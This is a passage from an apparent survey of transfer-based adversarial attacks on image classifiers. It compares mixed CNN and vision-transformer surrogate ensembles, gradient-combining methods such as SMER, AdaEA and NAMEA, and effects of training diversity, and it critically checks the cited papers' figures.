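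| ResNet-18, ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 48.4 | 52.1 | 48.4 |

These results are the strongest evidence for mixing. Among the sets of three, one CNN with two ViTs did as well against CNNs as three CNNs, and almost as well against ViTs as three ViTs. It had the highest plain mean (39.9, against 33.9 for three ViTs) and the highest score on the lower of the two family averages. Two CNNs with one ViT beat three CNNs against both families, though by only 1.5 points against CNNs. If the target has more than about a 17% chance of being a CNN, one of the two mixed sets has the highest expected success rate.

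The three-ViT ensemble has a small lead on ViT targets because of its result on Swin-B. It fooled Swin-B 49.7% of the time, against 16.4% for the mixed ensemble, which has ResNet-18 in place of Swin-T. On the other eight ViTs, the three-ViT ensemble averaged 40.0% and the mixed ensemble 40.5%.

The gain on CNNs extends beyond ResNet-18's own family. Replacing Swin-T with ResNet-18 raised the success rate by 16 to 21 points on the two VGGs and two DenseNets among the targets, and by 4.5 to 16 points on the three ResNets and the BiT. The comparison by Tang and colleagues lacked this check. The result suggests that a CNN surrogate helps against CNNs in general.

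Among sets of four surrogates, one CNN with three ViTs did best by both scores. But that set includes Swin-T, and the set with two of each does not. With Swin-B excluded from the targets, the one-CNN set's lead on ViTs drops from 5.4 points to about 1.8, and it is 2.6 points behind on CNNs, so the two ratios perform about equally well. Three CNNs with one ViT is clearly worse against ViTs. NAMEA reports no results for four CNNs or four ViTs, so its test shows which mixture is best at that size but not whether a mixture beats a single family.

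With only ViTs as surrogates, NAMEA's success rates are 41.1 on ViTs and 26.6 on CNNs, which doesn't support the paper's remark that there is no stark difference between the two families. Chen and colleagues saw a much wider gap of the same kind on CIFAR-10. Attacks built on ViTs do transfer to CNNs better than attacks built on CNNs transfer to ViTs, but this is a weaker claim than the paper's.

Three ViTs did far better against CNNs in the test by Tang and colleagues (70.9%) than in this one (26.6%), although the surrogates were the same. Tang and colleagues used momentum, twice the perturbation budget and fewer CNN targets. The larger budget may well be why all-ViT sets look more competitive in their test. If attacks on ViTs transfer to CNNs but need a stronger perturbation to succeed, a small budget would hurt an all-ViT set most against CNNs. *Ensemble Non-Attention* also gives success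 rates at 12/255 and 16/255, but only for its standard set of two CNNs and two ViTs and only as averages over both families, so we can't tell from them whether a larger budget helps all-ViT sets more than mixed ones.

### Larger or stronger sets from one family

Most of the ViTs in these comparisons are tiny, and Naseer and colleagues found that larger DeiTs become better surrogates once the attack uses their inner layers. Results from ensembles of only tiny ViTs may therefore understate how well ViTs work as surrogates.

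*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu et al., 2025) tested a stronger set consisting of ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and a version of DeiT-B trained to imitate another network. Before the attack, the method makes three altered copies of each surrogate. One copy randomly drops some attention heads, another multiplies the attention scores by random factors, and the third mixes shuffled features into the feed-forward layers. An automatic search sets the strength of each alteration by checking how well attacks on the altered model transfer to the other three surrogates. The attack then gives more weight to surrogates with a low loss, which are the ones it has not yet fooled, and takes steps three times the usual size.

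With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, Cao and colleagues' method achieved success rates of 98.4% on ViTs and 88.3% on CNNs, averaged over four base attacks. Plain averaging of the same four surrogates reached 70.5% and 48.1%. Cao and colleagues report a 15.3-point lead over SMER on CNNs, but the rates in their tables imply about 17.5 points. Three of the seven CNN targets were adversarially trained. On the other four, their method with momentum averaged 94.6%, and SMER averaged 86.6% with the same surrogates.

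Attacks from an all-ViT set can therefore transfer to CNNs about as well as those from the best mixed sets above, and probably better. But Cao and colleagues did not test a mixed set, so their result doesn't show that leaving out CNNs is better. Two of their four surrogates, PiT and Visformer, also use design features from CNNs, so the set is not purely ViT.

The results for hybrid targets are unusable. In all 20 rows of the table of CNN targets, the figure for MobileViTv2, which has both convolutional and attention layers, equals the average of the other seven columns to the last digit. The column is almost certainly an average printed under the wrong heading.

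In one side experiment, ten ordinary steps with plain averaging produced a perturbation that fooled two of its own surrogates, ViT-B/16 and the DeiT, less than 80% of the time. Tripling the step size, with no other change, raised the average success rate on CNN targets from 48.1% to 65.5%. This affects all the other comparisons, because a ten-step test may partly measure how quickly each set of surrogates lets the attack converge, as well as how well the finished perturbation transfers.

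An attacker can also use only CNNs, but many more of them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, collected 20 CNNs, including ResNets, VGGs and DenseNets, and ran a momentum attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Attacks that simply averaged the logits of four CNNs fooled ViT-B 54.7% of the time and Swin-B 52.0%. Using all 20 raised the rates to 85.5% and 87.4%, but took five times the computing time and memory.

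In the test by Tang and colleagues, replacing two of the four CNNs with tiny ViTs raised the average success rate on ViT targets from 51.6% to 83.4%. The two ViTs helped against ViT targets roughly as much as sixteen extra CNNs did, though the targets and attacks differed. Unlike the swap, adding the sixteen CNNs did not weaken the attack on CNN targets, where the success rate rose from about 90% to 99%.

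Papers report fairly similar success rates for CNN-only ensembles against transformers, which makes the comparison a little safer. Tang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found that momentum attacks using four CNNs at 16/255 fool ViTs slightly more than half the time. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, plain averaging over four CNNs fools the four transformers 54% of the time on average, though ViT was much harder to fool than the other three.

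Yang and colleagues also ran the attack with four of the 20 CNNs chosen at random at each step, which takes the time and memory of only four models. Each CNN has a 20% chance of selection at a step, so a ten-step attack uses about 18 of the 20 on average (20 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 17.9). The attack fooled ViT-B 77.3% of the time and Swin-B 78.6%, which is about three-quarters of the gain from using all 20 at every step.

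A better base attack closes much of the gap as well. PGN, which looks for regions where the loss is both high and flat, fooled ViT-B 87.4% of the time and Swin-B 82.0% using only four CNNs. It takes a lot of computation because it calculates gradients on 20 altered copies of the image at each step. Using all 20 CNNs raised the rates to 95.6% and 93.2%. With such an attack, adding a ViT surrogate has less room to improve the results, and the mixed sets above would need to be retested under the same attack.

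### Which models, or which mixture

Each of these comparisons represents a composition by one or two particular sets, and small sets vary a great deal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, drew surrogates at random from a pool of 64 CNNs, ViTs and other classifiers and ran targeted attacks with a budget of 8/255. The success rate followed

success rate = a · log T + C

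where T is the number of surrogates, a depends mainly on the target's architecture, and C on the target, the chosen label and the attack's settings. Each doubling of the set therefore adds about the same number of points. But when T was small, the measured rates varied widely depending on which models were in the set.

The effect of mixing can depend heavily on which CNN is added. On CIFAR-10, replacing DeiT-T with Inception-v3 in the set of three ViTs cut the plain average's success rate on CNN targets from 36.7% to 15.4%, although Inception-v3 is itself a CNN. On ImageNet, the same swap under SMER barely changed the success rate on CNN targets, while replacing Swin-T with ResNet-18 under NAMEA raised it by 15 points. A paper that used only one CNN would find that mixing works if it chose ResNet-18 and that it fails if it chose Inception-v3.

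Theory gives only a general reason to mix. Yao and colleagues proved in 2025 that their upper bound on transferability error tightens as surrogates become more numerous and less dependent on one another. But in their experiments, which used small networks and no ViTs, the diversity term was at most about a tenth the size of the loss. This suggests that whether each surrogate helps to produce a strong perturbation matters more than how much the surrogates disagree.

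A test could separate the effect of mixing families from the effect of the particular models chosen by drawing many mixed and single-family sets at random from a large pool, keeping the number of surrogates and gradient calculations equal, and excluding any target closely related to a surrogate. The 64-model pool would have allowed most of this, but Liu and colleagues varied the size of the set and chose its models at random, without controlling the mix of families.

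## How attacks combine the gradients of unlike models

The gain from a mixed ensemble depends heavily on the rule that combines its surrogates. On CIFAR-10, adding ResNet-18 to three ViTs made the plain average 15 points weaker on ViT targets but did not weaken AdaEA. The usual explanation is that CNN and ViT gradients point in very different directions, so averaging them loses part of each. Some attacks are designed to reduce this difference, while others keep it and let each surrogate guide the perturbation in turn or in its own part of the image.

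### What a plain average loses

Suppose the gradient of a CNN's loss on a three-pixel image is (4, −2, 1), so raising the first pixel by one level adds 4 to the loss. The gradient of a ViT's loss is (−1, 2, 2). The attack may move each pixel by one level. The table shows what five rules would do if the gradients stayed the same as the image changed.

| Rule | Pixel changes | Change in CNN loss | Change in ViT loss |
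|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the CNN only | +1, −1, +1 | +7 | −1 |
| Follow the ViT only | −1, +1, +1 | −5 | +5 |
| Plain average | +1, 0, +1 | +5 | +1 |
| Change only pixels where the two agree | 0, 0, +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Scale both gradients to the same total size, then average | +1, +1, +1 | +3 | +3 |

The plain average doesn't change the middle pixel because −2 and +2 cancel. At the first pixel it follows the CNN's gradient, which is larger there. The CNN's loss therefore rises almost as much as if it were the only target, while the ViT's rises by a fifth of what it could. Keeping only the pixels where the two gradients have the same sign treats the models more equally but loses most of the attack's strength. Scaling the gradients before averaging them gives the best result for whichever model's loss rises less.

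Averaging the losses of several surrogates averages their gradients, while averaging their logits or probabilities also changes how much each model contributes to the combined gradient.

The gradients of real models are closer to perpendicular than to opposed. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed (it is −0.44 in the example). *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average of 0.185 among the surrogates of a momentum attack and 0.024 between surrogates and targets. The first figure may be too high, because it seems to include each surrogate's similarity of 1 to itself. If the entries of two gradients were normally distributed, a similarity of 0.024 would mean that the models agree on which way to move a pixel 50.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that models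 with more similar architectures have more similar gradients.

When two models' gradients are perpendicular and equal in size, a step along their average raises each model's loss about 71% as much as a step of the same length aimed at that model alone. With four such gradients, the figure is 50%. An attacker can accept this reduction or look for a better way to combine the gradients.

### Reducing the disagreement

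The earliest of these remedies is SVRE, from *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021). Before each real step, it takes a series of trial steps, each with one randomly chosen surrogate m:

g = ∇Lₘ(x̃) − ∇Lₘ(x) + ḡ

Here x is the image at the start of the series, x̃ is the trial image so far, and ḡ is the plain average of all the surrogates' gradients at x. Surrogate m contributes only the change in its gradient from x to x̃. At the first trial step, x̃ equals x, so that change is zero and the attack follows ḡ. Later steps differ from ḡ only by the change in gradient.

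AdaEA, from Chen and colleagues, changes the average itself in two ways. It starts by building a trial image from each surrogate's gradient and testing it on all the others. If s(k,i) is the loss of surrogate k on the trial image built from surrogate i, then surrogate i receives the score

ρᵢ = β/(K − 1) × Σ s(k,i) / s(k,k)

where K is the number of surrogates, the sum covers every k except i, and β is 10. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose one surrogate's trial image raises the others' losses to 60% of what their own trial images achieve, and another's to 50%. Their scores are 6 and 5, and the softmax gives the first 2.7 times the weight of the second. Raising β helped attacks on ViTs and hurt attacks on CNNs, which suggests that the weights tend to favour the ViT surrogates.

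AdaEA's other change is a filter. At each pixel, every surrogate's gradient is a list of three numbers, one per colour. AdaEA computes the cosine similarity between these lists for every pair of surrogates and averages the results. Where the average is −0.3 or lower, it sets the combined gradient to zero, so a plain I-FGSM attack leaves that pixel unchanged for that step.

Chen and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10 with two CNNs and two ViTs as surrogates. The plain average fooled CNN targets 30.0% of the time and ViT targets 23.9%. The weights alone raised these rates to 39.5% and 40.2%, the filter alone to 38.3% and 47.6%, and both together to 40.9% and 49.7%. Each part alone produced more than half of the full method's gain on both kinds of target, and the filter alone came within three points of the full method.

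The filter's result is hard to reconcile with its description. The average similarity among four surrogates cannot fall below −1/3, which is its value if the two CNNs agree perfectly and point exactly opposite to two ViTs that also agree. A threshold of −0.3 therefore blanks only pixels where the conflict is nearly total, which would be about 3.5% of pixels if the four gradients pointed in random directions. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold in a test with one CNN and one ViT, where the similarity can fall to −1 and the filter would blank 35% of pixels if the gradients were random. Either CNN and ViT gradients conflict far more than random gradients would at many pixels, or the code differs from the formula.

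CWA, the method of *Rethinking Model Ensemble*, also seeks agreement. Wang and colleagues describe one part that looks for images around which the loss stays high and another that encourages the surrogates' gradients to line up. The effect on alignment is small. CWA raised the similarity between surrogates and targets from 0.024 to 0.032, which under the same assumption as before raises the share of pixels in agreement from 50.8% to 51.0%.

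*Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position with an attack called HEAT. HEAT stacks the surrogates' gradients as the rows of a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the rows. It adds up the leading directions, each multiplied by its singular value, to get a shared direction. It then weights the surrogates partly by how well their perturbations work on the others and partly by how they differ. Ma and colleagues report clear gains over earlier ensemble attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

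HEAT can't be reimplemented without clarifying two of its formulas. The singular directions v and −v are equally valid, and the formula for the sum doesn't determine which one raises the loss. According to the text, surrogates whose gradients resemble the others' get larger weights, but the formula divides by that resemblance, which gives them smaller weights, so it is unclear whether the weighting is meant to favor agreement or difference.

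*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) studies patterns applied to real objects to mislead object detectors. It reports that an existing ensemble attack with very different surrogates transferred worse than an attack built on a single model. It argues that discarding the conflicting parts of the gradients weakens the attack and loses what each model contributes, so it corrects the gradients' directions instead. The simplest such correction subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other. In the three-pixel example, this gives (3.3, −0.7, 2.3) for the CNN and (0.1, 1.4, 2.3) for the ViT. Their sum raises all three pixels and increases both losses by 3, compared with 1 and 2 under the strict filter.

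### Following one model at a time

Tang and colleagues reject the aim of making surrogates agree. They argue that forcing unlike models towards a common direction sacrifices what each does well, and that this hurts most when the target belongs to another family. Their attack, SMER, also takes trial steps before each real step, but each one follows a single surrogate's own gradient, with no correction towards the average:

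x̃ₖ₊₁ = Clip( x̃ₖ + α · sign( ∇L( f(x̃ₖ), y ) ) )

Here f is the surrogate used at the current step. SMER goes through the surrogates in random order, using each once before repeating any. With four surrogates, it takes 16 trial steps. In the momentum version, it divides each gradient by its total size and adds the result to a running sum. After the last trial step, it discards the trial image and uses the running sum to take one real step.

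If gradients stayed constant, SMER would reduce to the last row of the three-pixel table, an average of gradients scaled to the same size. But SMER computes each surrogate's gradient on an image that the other surrogates have already altered. For example, if a step on the ViT has just undone a change, the CNN's next gradient may point toward restoring that change or replacing it with one elsewhere.

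SMER also adjusts a weight ωᵢ for each surrogate after every trial step. The reward is the loss of the weighted ensemble on the trial image:

R = L( ω₁f₁(x̃) + … + ωₖfₖ(x̃), y )

Tang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but an ordinary gradient optimizer adjusts the weights to lower −ln R, which tends to favour surrogates that the image already fools. The weights also have limited influence. Each one multiplies a surrogate's logits, but SMER then divides the gradient by its total size, so a larger weight can't enlarge that surrogate's step and only changes how sharply peaked its probabilities are.

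In Tang and colleagues' ablation, adjusting the ensemble weights improved on the plain average, and stepping through the surrogates one at a time improved on that. Visiting them in random order instead of a fixed one added about 5 points. However, all the surrogates were CNNs and the targets were adversarially trained CNNs, so the ablation doesn't show what either technique adds to an ensemble that mixes CNNs and transformers.

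### Dividing the image between the models

Two other attacks use location in the image to resolve the conflict between the models' gradients. The older one is the self-attention blended gradient attack (SAGA), from Mahmood and colleagues' 2021 paper. It is a white-box attack on a defence that pairs a ViT with a BiT and picks one of them at random to classify each image. On ImageNet, where the defence used the 512-pixel ViT-L/16, an attack on the ViT alone fools the ViT every time but the BiT only 26.3% of the time, so it succeeds against the defence about 63% of the time. To do better, an attack has to make single images that fool both models.

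SAGA adds up the gradients in this way:

G = Σ αₖ ∇Lₖ + Σ αᵥ φᵥ ⊙ ∇Lᵥ

The first sum runs over the CNNs and the second over the ViTs. The α's are weights that the attacker sets by hand, and ⊙ multiplies two grids pixel by pixel. The map φᵥ estimates how much each part of the image influences the ViT's decision. SAGA computes it by combining the attention weights of all the layers, accounting for skip connections, and multiplying the result by the image.

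Attention weights and pixel values are never negative, so φᵥ can't reverse the ViT's gradient anywhere and only makes it stronger in some places than in others. The combined gradient tends to follow the ViT's direction where the ViT's attention is high and the CNN's direction elsewhere.

With ε at about 16/255, SAGA fooled the ImageNet pair 91.8% of the time, so at least roughly 84% of the images fooled both models. It reached 74.0% on CIFAR-10 and 84.4% on CIFAR-100. On all three datasets, it beat the best single-model attack and a plain sum of gradients. The plain sum lacked both the weights and the attention maps, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them helped.

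The attacker had both models' weights, so these are not transfer rates. They do show that for most pictures, a perturbation within the usual budget can fool both families. The same kind of pairing held up better against an attacker without the weights. Mahmood and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 to imitate the CIFAR-10 defence and crafted attacks on the imitator, but the defence still labelled 57% of the images correctly. They also tried CNN imitators, which worked less well, but did not try a mixed set of CNNs and ViTs.

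NAMEA, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, uses regions differently. It starts from the idea that what a CNN ignores is often what a ViT relies on, and the reverse, for which the paper's masking test gave only partial support. Before each real step, NAMEA makes two series of 16 trial steps:

1. One series attacks the surrogates in turn on the whole image, much as SMER does but without the changing weights.
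2. The other locates the region that the current surrogate relies on, using Grad-CAM, and covers it with random noise. The surrogate's gradient then comes from an image in which only the rest is intact.

The real step combines the two results:

g = g₁ + g₂ ⊙ (1 − M)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the final gradients of the two series, and M is 1 inside the region that the last surrogate relied on and 0 outside it. The mask keeps the second gradient from interfering with the first inside that region. In the second series only, NAMEA also enlarges gradients in a CNN's middle layers and shrinks the weakest gradient channels in a ViT.

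Removing the second series lowered the average success rate by 9.2 points, removing the first lowered it by 7.4, and removing the layer and channel adjustments lowered it by 2. Filling the covered region with plain black or white instead of noise lowered it by about 2.7. Replacing the ignored regions with random patches, or with the regions the surrogates rely on, also gave worse results, so the choice of region seems to matter.

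One ablation fits the paper's explanation less well. Results barely changed whether the second series used the same surrogate as the first, another from the same family, or one from the other family. The paper attributes this to the random order, which gives every surrogate a turn anyway. NAMEA may still benefit from the regions that models ignore, but this test provides no evidence that it needs CNNs and ViTs to complement each other.

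### The methods in one test

*Ensemble Non-Attention* also ran the main methods under the same conditions. The surrogates were ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T and DeiT-T, the budget was 8/255, and the targets were nine ViTs and eight CNNs. The table gives average success rates in percent and the time per image with DI-MI-FGSM.

| Method | I-FGSM, ViT targets | I-FGSM, CNN targets | DI-MI-FGSM, ViT targets | DI-MI-FGSM, CNN targets | Seconds per image |
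|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20.3 | 27.6 | 50.0 | 63.5 | 0.03 |
| SVRE | 18.9 | 32.4 | 55.8 | 70.4 | 0.21 |
| AdaEA | 30.8 | 41.6 | 54.8 | 63.9 | 0.10 |
| CWA | 30.5 | 21.3 | 61.4 | 70.3 | 0.05 |
| SMER | 32.6 | 38.7 | 72.1 | 78.5 | 0.70 |
| NAMEA | 46.7 | 51.0 | 77.5 | 83.7 | 0.91 |

NAMEA did best in every column, but the order of the other methods depends on the base attack. With I-FGSM, AdaEA and SMER perform about the same. With momentum and random resizing, SMER is 17 points ahead of AdaEA on ViTs and 15 points ahead on CNNs. AdaEA is only 0.4 points ahead of the plain average on CNNs.

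Tang and colleagues found the same pattern with the same four surrogates at 16/255. SMER and AdaEA were nearly tied on ViTs when the base attack was I-FGSM (75.6% and 75.4%), and SMER led by about 4 points on CNNs. With TI-DIM, which combines momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing over neighbouring pixels, SMER led by 29 points on ViTs and 20 on CNNs. Two research groups, one of them promoting a rival method, therefore agree that keeping the disagreement helps mainly when the base attack is strong.

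Part of SMER's lead may come from averaging over more random versions of the image, as the strongest single-surrogate attacks do, and disagreement may have little to do with it. SMER calculates 16 gradients for each real step, and with random resizing each one can come from a differently resized image. The plain average calculates four gradients per step.

SMER takes 23 times as long as the plain average, and NAMEA takes 30 times as long. A fairer comparison would let the plain average spend the same time on extra steps or extra resized copies, but none of these papers tried that. *Ensemble Non-Attention* ran SMER with as many altered images per trial step as NAMEA uses, and NAMEA still did better. This makes it less likely that NAMEA's lead over SMER comes from computation alone, but it doesn't test whether SMER's lead over the plain average does.

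The base attack matters about as much as how the gradients are combined. Plain averaging with momentum and resizing beat NAMEA without them on both ViTs (50.0% vs. 46.7%) and CNNs (63.5% vs. 51.0%).

Switching to a better rule for combining gradients helped more than adding surrogates to the plain average. Averaging the gradients of eight surrogates fooled the 17 targets at a mean rate of 72.0%, while SMER reached 75.1% with four. The eight-surrogate result is also inflated, because one of the four added surrogates, ConViT-B, was itself a target. A larger perturbation budget narrows the differences between rules. NAMEA's lead over the plain average falls from 24 points at 8/255 to 17.5 at 16/255.

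In the paper's supplementary test of two more base attacks, TIM and DI-TIM-FGSM, five of the methods have identical CNN results under both attacks. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it makes NAMEA appear to lead SMER by 26 points on CNNs, so these figures are best ignored.

### Why the rankings change between papers

SVRE's results vary between papers by much more than any difference between AdaEA and SMER. The table shows how many points SVRE gained or lost against the plain average in three papers that used the same four surrogates.

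| Source | Dataset | Base attack | CNN targets | ViT targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet | I-FGSM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tang and colleagues | ImageNet | I-FGSM | +5.4 | −6.5 |
| *Ensemble Non-Attention* | ImageNet | I-FGSM | +4.8 | −1.4 |
| Tang and colleagues | ImageNet | TI-DIM | +9.0 | +10.0 |
| *Ensemble Non-Attention* | ImageNet | DI-MI-FGSM | +6.9 | +5.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Random resizing | −37.4 | −40.5 |
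| *Ensemble Non-Attention* | CIFAR-10 | DI-MI-FGSM | +20.4 | +27.9 |

On CIFAR-10, one paper found that SVRE halved the success rate of the plain average, and another found that it raised the rate by more than 20 percentage points. Both used the same budget and a base attack with random resizing. One likely cause of the difference is the number of trial steps. Chen and colleagues ran four, so each surrogate was used in about one step, while Tang and colleagues ran 16 in their own tests. If that is the cause, testing a rival method with too few trial steps would make a paper's own method look better.

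Wang and colleagues' benchmark is a more neutral check because it compares methods rather than introducing one. They ran most of these attacks with four CNN surrogates, usually with momentum, at a perturbation limit of 16/255. Across all 13 test models and defences, plain averaging scored 66.8%, SVRE 66.2%, AdaEA 67.1%, SMER 65.3% and CWA 59.7%.

Those averages include the four surrogates, which nearly every method fools, so the transformer targets are more informative. On those targets, plain averaging reached 54.4%, SVRE 54.2%, AdaEA 54.1%, SMER 55.3% and CWA 39.7%. SMER's lead over plain averaging in the benchmark was 0.9 points, compared with the 12 points Tang and colleagues reported in a test that also used four CNN surrogates with momentum, against ViTs designed to be robust.

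In Wang and colleagues' own results, AdaEA beats equal-weight averaging by 0.3 points overall, and SVRE, CWA and SMER fall below it. These results don't support their claims that equal-weight averaging is suboptimal and that all four methods beat it. MBA clearly did better, reaching 71% on the transformers. It attacks many versions of a surrogate, sampled after a single round of further training, instead of changing how the gradients of a few fixed models are combined.

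The benchmark doesn't answer the question for mixed ensembles, because the gradients of its four CNNs conflict less, which leaves these methods less to resolve. It also omits NAMEA, so the evidence for NAMEA's lead comes from the paper that introduced it.

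## Differences in training data and training procedure

Two networks with the same architecture can still respond differently to an attack if they were trained differently. The MBA attack exploits this by sampling retrained versions of its surrogate. Wang and colleagues also list better surrogate training as a way to reduce overfitting to one architecture. How much variety an attacker gains depends on whether they change the random seed, the optimizer settings, the training regime or the images.

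### One architecture, many training runs

Hwang and colleagues gathered many versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-S. For pairs of these versions, they calculated SAT, their score for how easily attacks transfer between two models. The table shows the average scores converted to transfer rates in percent. These rates are geometric means, like the 15% average for their 69 architectures.

| What differs | SAT, ResNet-50 | Rate, ResNet-50 | SAT, ViT-S | Rate, ViT-S |
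|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 | 69 | 4.21 | 67 |
| Optimizer settings | 4.05 | 57 | 4.22 | 68 |
| Training regime | 3.27 | 26 | 3.44 | 31 |
| Architecture (all 69 models) | 2.73 | 15 | 2.73 | 15 |

The first row covers 21 ResNet-50s and 16 ViT-S models, each trained from scratch with a different seed. An attack on one of them fooled another about two-thirds of the time at 8/255, so even an attacker who copies the target's architecture and recipe will often fail. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes a similar test with 102 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, two as surrogates and 100 as targets. The overall agreement between the two surrogates' transfer results was about 0.8, so it matters somewhat which copy the attacker trains.

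For the second row, Hwang and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay at random. This lowered the transfer rate for ResNet-50 but not for ViT-S. However, the ResNets' learning rates varied by a factor of 50 and the ViTs' by only a factor of five, because ViT training became unstable above the standard value. The ViTs may therefore look less sensitive only because their settings varied less.

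A training regime is the full training recipe, including data augmentation and the type of supervision. The 22 ResNet-50s in this row include five with different augmentation methods and ten with updated recipes. The seven ViT-S models include three that were first trained with self-supervision, which uses images without labels. The models also differ in seed and usually in optimizer settings, so the row measures the combined effect of these differences.

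Hwang and colleagues conclude that a new architecture adds more diversity than retraining an old one. But on the SAT scale, changing the training regime accounts for 64% of the drop from the seed row to the architecture row for ResNet-50, and 52% for ViT-S. The 69 architectures also had different training recipes, so the 15% does not measure the effect of architecture alone.

Some of the ResNet-50s differ in more than their training procedure. Two of them learned from around a billion extra unlabelled images, and they appear in 41 of the 231 pairs. If those pairs were as dissimilar as the average pair of architectures, leaving them out would raise the transfer rate only from 26% to about 30%, so the extra data probably explains little of the drop. Four other ResNet-50s come from the GluonCV library. At least one of these, labelled "v1c", probably has different first layers, because the ResNet-101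 with that label starts with three 3×3 filters instead of one 7×7 filter. That ResNet-101 also fell into a different group from the ordinary ResNet-101.

### BiT and ResNet as a test case

Mahmood and colleagues included two BiT models and two ResNets in their ImageNet tests. All four are CNNs with residual layers, but the BiT models were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of labelled images, and use different normalization layers. BiT-152 is the larger BiT, with 152 layers at four times the usual width. The table gives success rates in percent, with surrogates in rows and targets in columns.

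| Surrogate | BiT-50 | BiT-152 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-50 | – | 24.9 | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| BiT-152 | 28.0 | – | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.3 | 24.4 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 54.1 | 26.8 | 89.4 | – |

Attacks from ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 86.7% of the time, while attacks from BiT-50 fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time. This shows that attacks from a CNN surrogate can transfer poorly to a CNN target, even one with a nearly identical layout, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the pretraining data or the normalization. In Hwang and colleagues' grouping, a ResNet-50 with group normalization, the type that BiT uses, stayed in the same group as the ordinary ResNets. Normalization alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the groups are too coarse to rule it out.

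BiT-50 seems to be a weak surrogate in general, so its low transfer rate to ResNet-50 may also have little to do with differences between the two models. It did no better against BiT-152, which shares its pretraining data and normalization, than against ResNet-50. Averaged over both directions, the rate is 40% between BiT-50 and ResNet-50 but only 26% between the two BiTs. BiT-152 seems to be a hard target because of its size.

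The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that pretraining matters. The ViTs and BiTs in that test were pretrained on a larger dataset, and the ResNets apparently were not. Attacks from the four ViTs, one of which is a hybrid that includes a ResNet, fooled BiT-50, a CNN, between 42.5% and 61.0% of the time, compared with 22% for attacks from the two ResNets. The ResNets were also much smaller, and they probably took 32-pixel images while the pretrained models took enlarged ones, so these differences could also explain the gap. On ImageNet, the ResNets were better surrogates against BiT-50 than the ViTs were.

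Pretraining also matters when the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model. On the CIFAR datasets, Mahmood and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model and attacked one copy from the other. On CIFAR-100, attacks succeeded 94% to 100% of the time for the six pretrained models, but only 71% and 79% of the time for the two ResNets. This is probably because both copies of a pretrained model started from the same published weights and differed only in their fine-tuning. If so, an attacker who can identify the public model behind a target has almost white-box access to it.

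### Checkpoints from a single training run

An attacker can also get many surrogates from one training run by saving checkpoints of the network's weights as it learns. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, argue that a network first learns features any model needs for the task, and later details specific to its own training images and design. Attacks on earlier checkpoints should therefore transfer better.

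They estimate how far a checkpoint has gone down that path from its accuracy gap, which is its accuracy on the training images minus its accuracy on separate validation images. Each checkpoint t gets a weight:

pₜ = e^(−k · gapₜ) / Σ e^(−k · gapᵢ)

The sum runs over all checkpoints, and k is 1. If the gap is in percentage points, as the reported weights seem to imply, a checkpoint with a gap of 2 points gets 20 times the weight of one with a gap of 5. The method drops checkpoints whose validation accuracy is too low, then keeps the others from the highest weight down until their weights reach 98% of the total. This leaves about 40 checkpoints. The weights are used only to choose the checkpoints, and the attack averages their gradients equally.

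Li and colleagues compared this with a mixed ensemble of ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T and DeiT-T on ImageNet, using I-FGSM with a budget of 16/255. The table gives average success rates in percent on four CNNs and four ViTs.

| Surrogates | CNN targets | ViT targets |
|---|---|---|
| Four mixed models, plain average | 52.4 | 37.6 |
| Four mixed models, AdaEA | 52.1 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints | 89.1 | 33.3 |
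| ResNet-18 checkpoints, four at random per step | 82.1 | 26.8 |
| ViT-T checkpoints | 40.7 | 45.9 |
| ResNet-18 and ViT-T checkpoints | 91.1 | 61.8 |

Checkpoints of one ResNet-18 beat the mixed ensemble by 37 points on CNNs but trailed it by 4 on ViTs. Checkpoints of one ViT-T beat it by 8 points on ViTs but trailed it by 12 on CNNs. The claim that the method consistently outperforms ensemble attacks therefore holds only when the target belongs to the surrogate's own family, or when the attacker uses both training runs. Adding the ViT-T checkpoints to the ResNet-18 ones raised the success rate on ViTs by 28 points without weakening the attack on CNNs, so mixing families still helps when each family already supplies dozens of surrogates.

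The attack still led by 30 points on CNNs when it used only four random checkpoints per step, the same number of models as in the mixed ensemble, so most of its advantage on CNNs doesn't come from extra computation per step. But the comparison doesn't include an ordinary attack on the finished ResNet-18, so it is unclear how much of that lead comes from the checkpoints and how much from dropping three surrogates that may transfer less well to CNNs.

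Li and colleagues also compared equal numbers of models, though only with CNNs on CIFAR-10. Forty finished networks, ten from each of four architectures, reached 98.2% with plain averaging, and the checkpoints of one ResNet-18 reached 99.9%. Plain averaging had reached 91.7% with one network per architecture, so extra seeds alone closed most of the gap to the checkpoints. These rates are too close to 100% to show much about which kind of variety is better.

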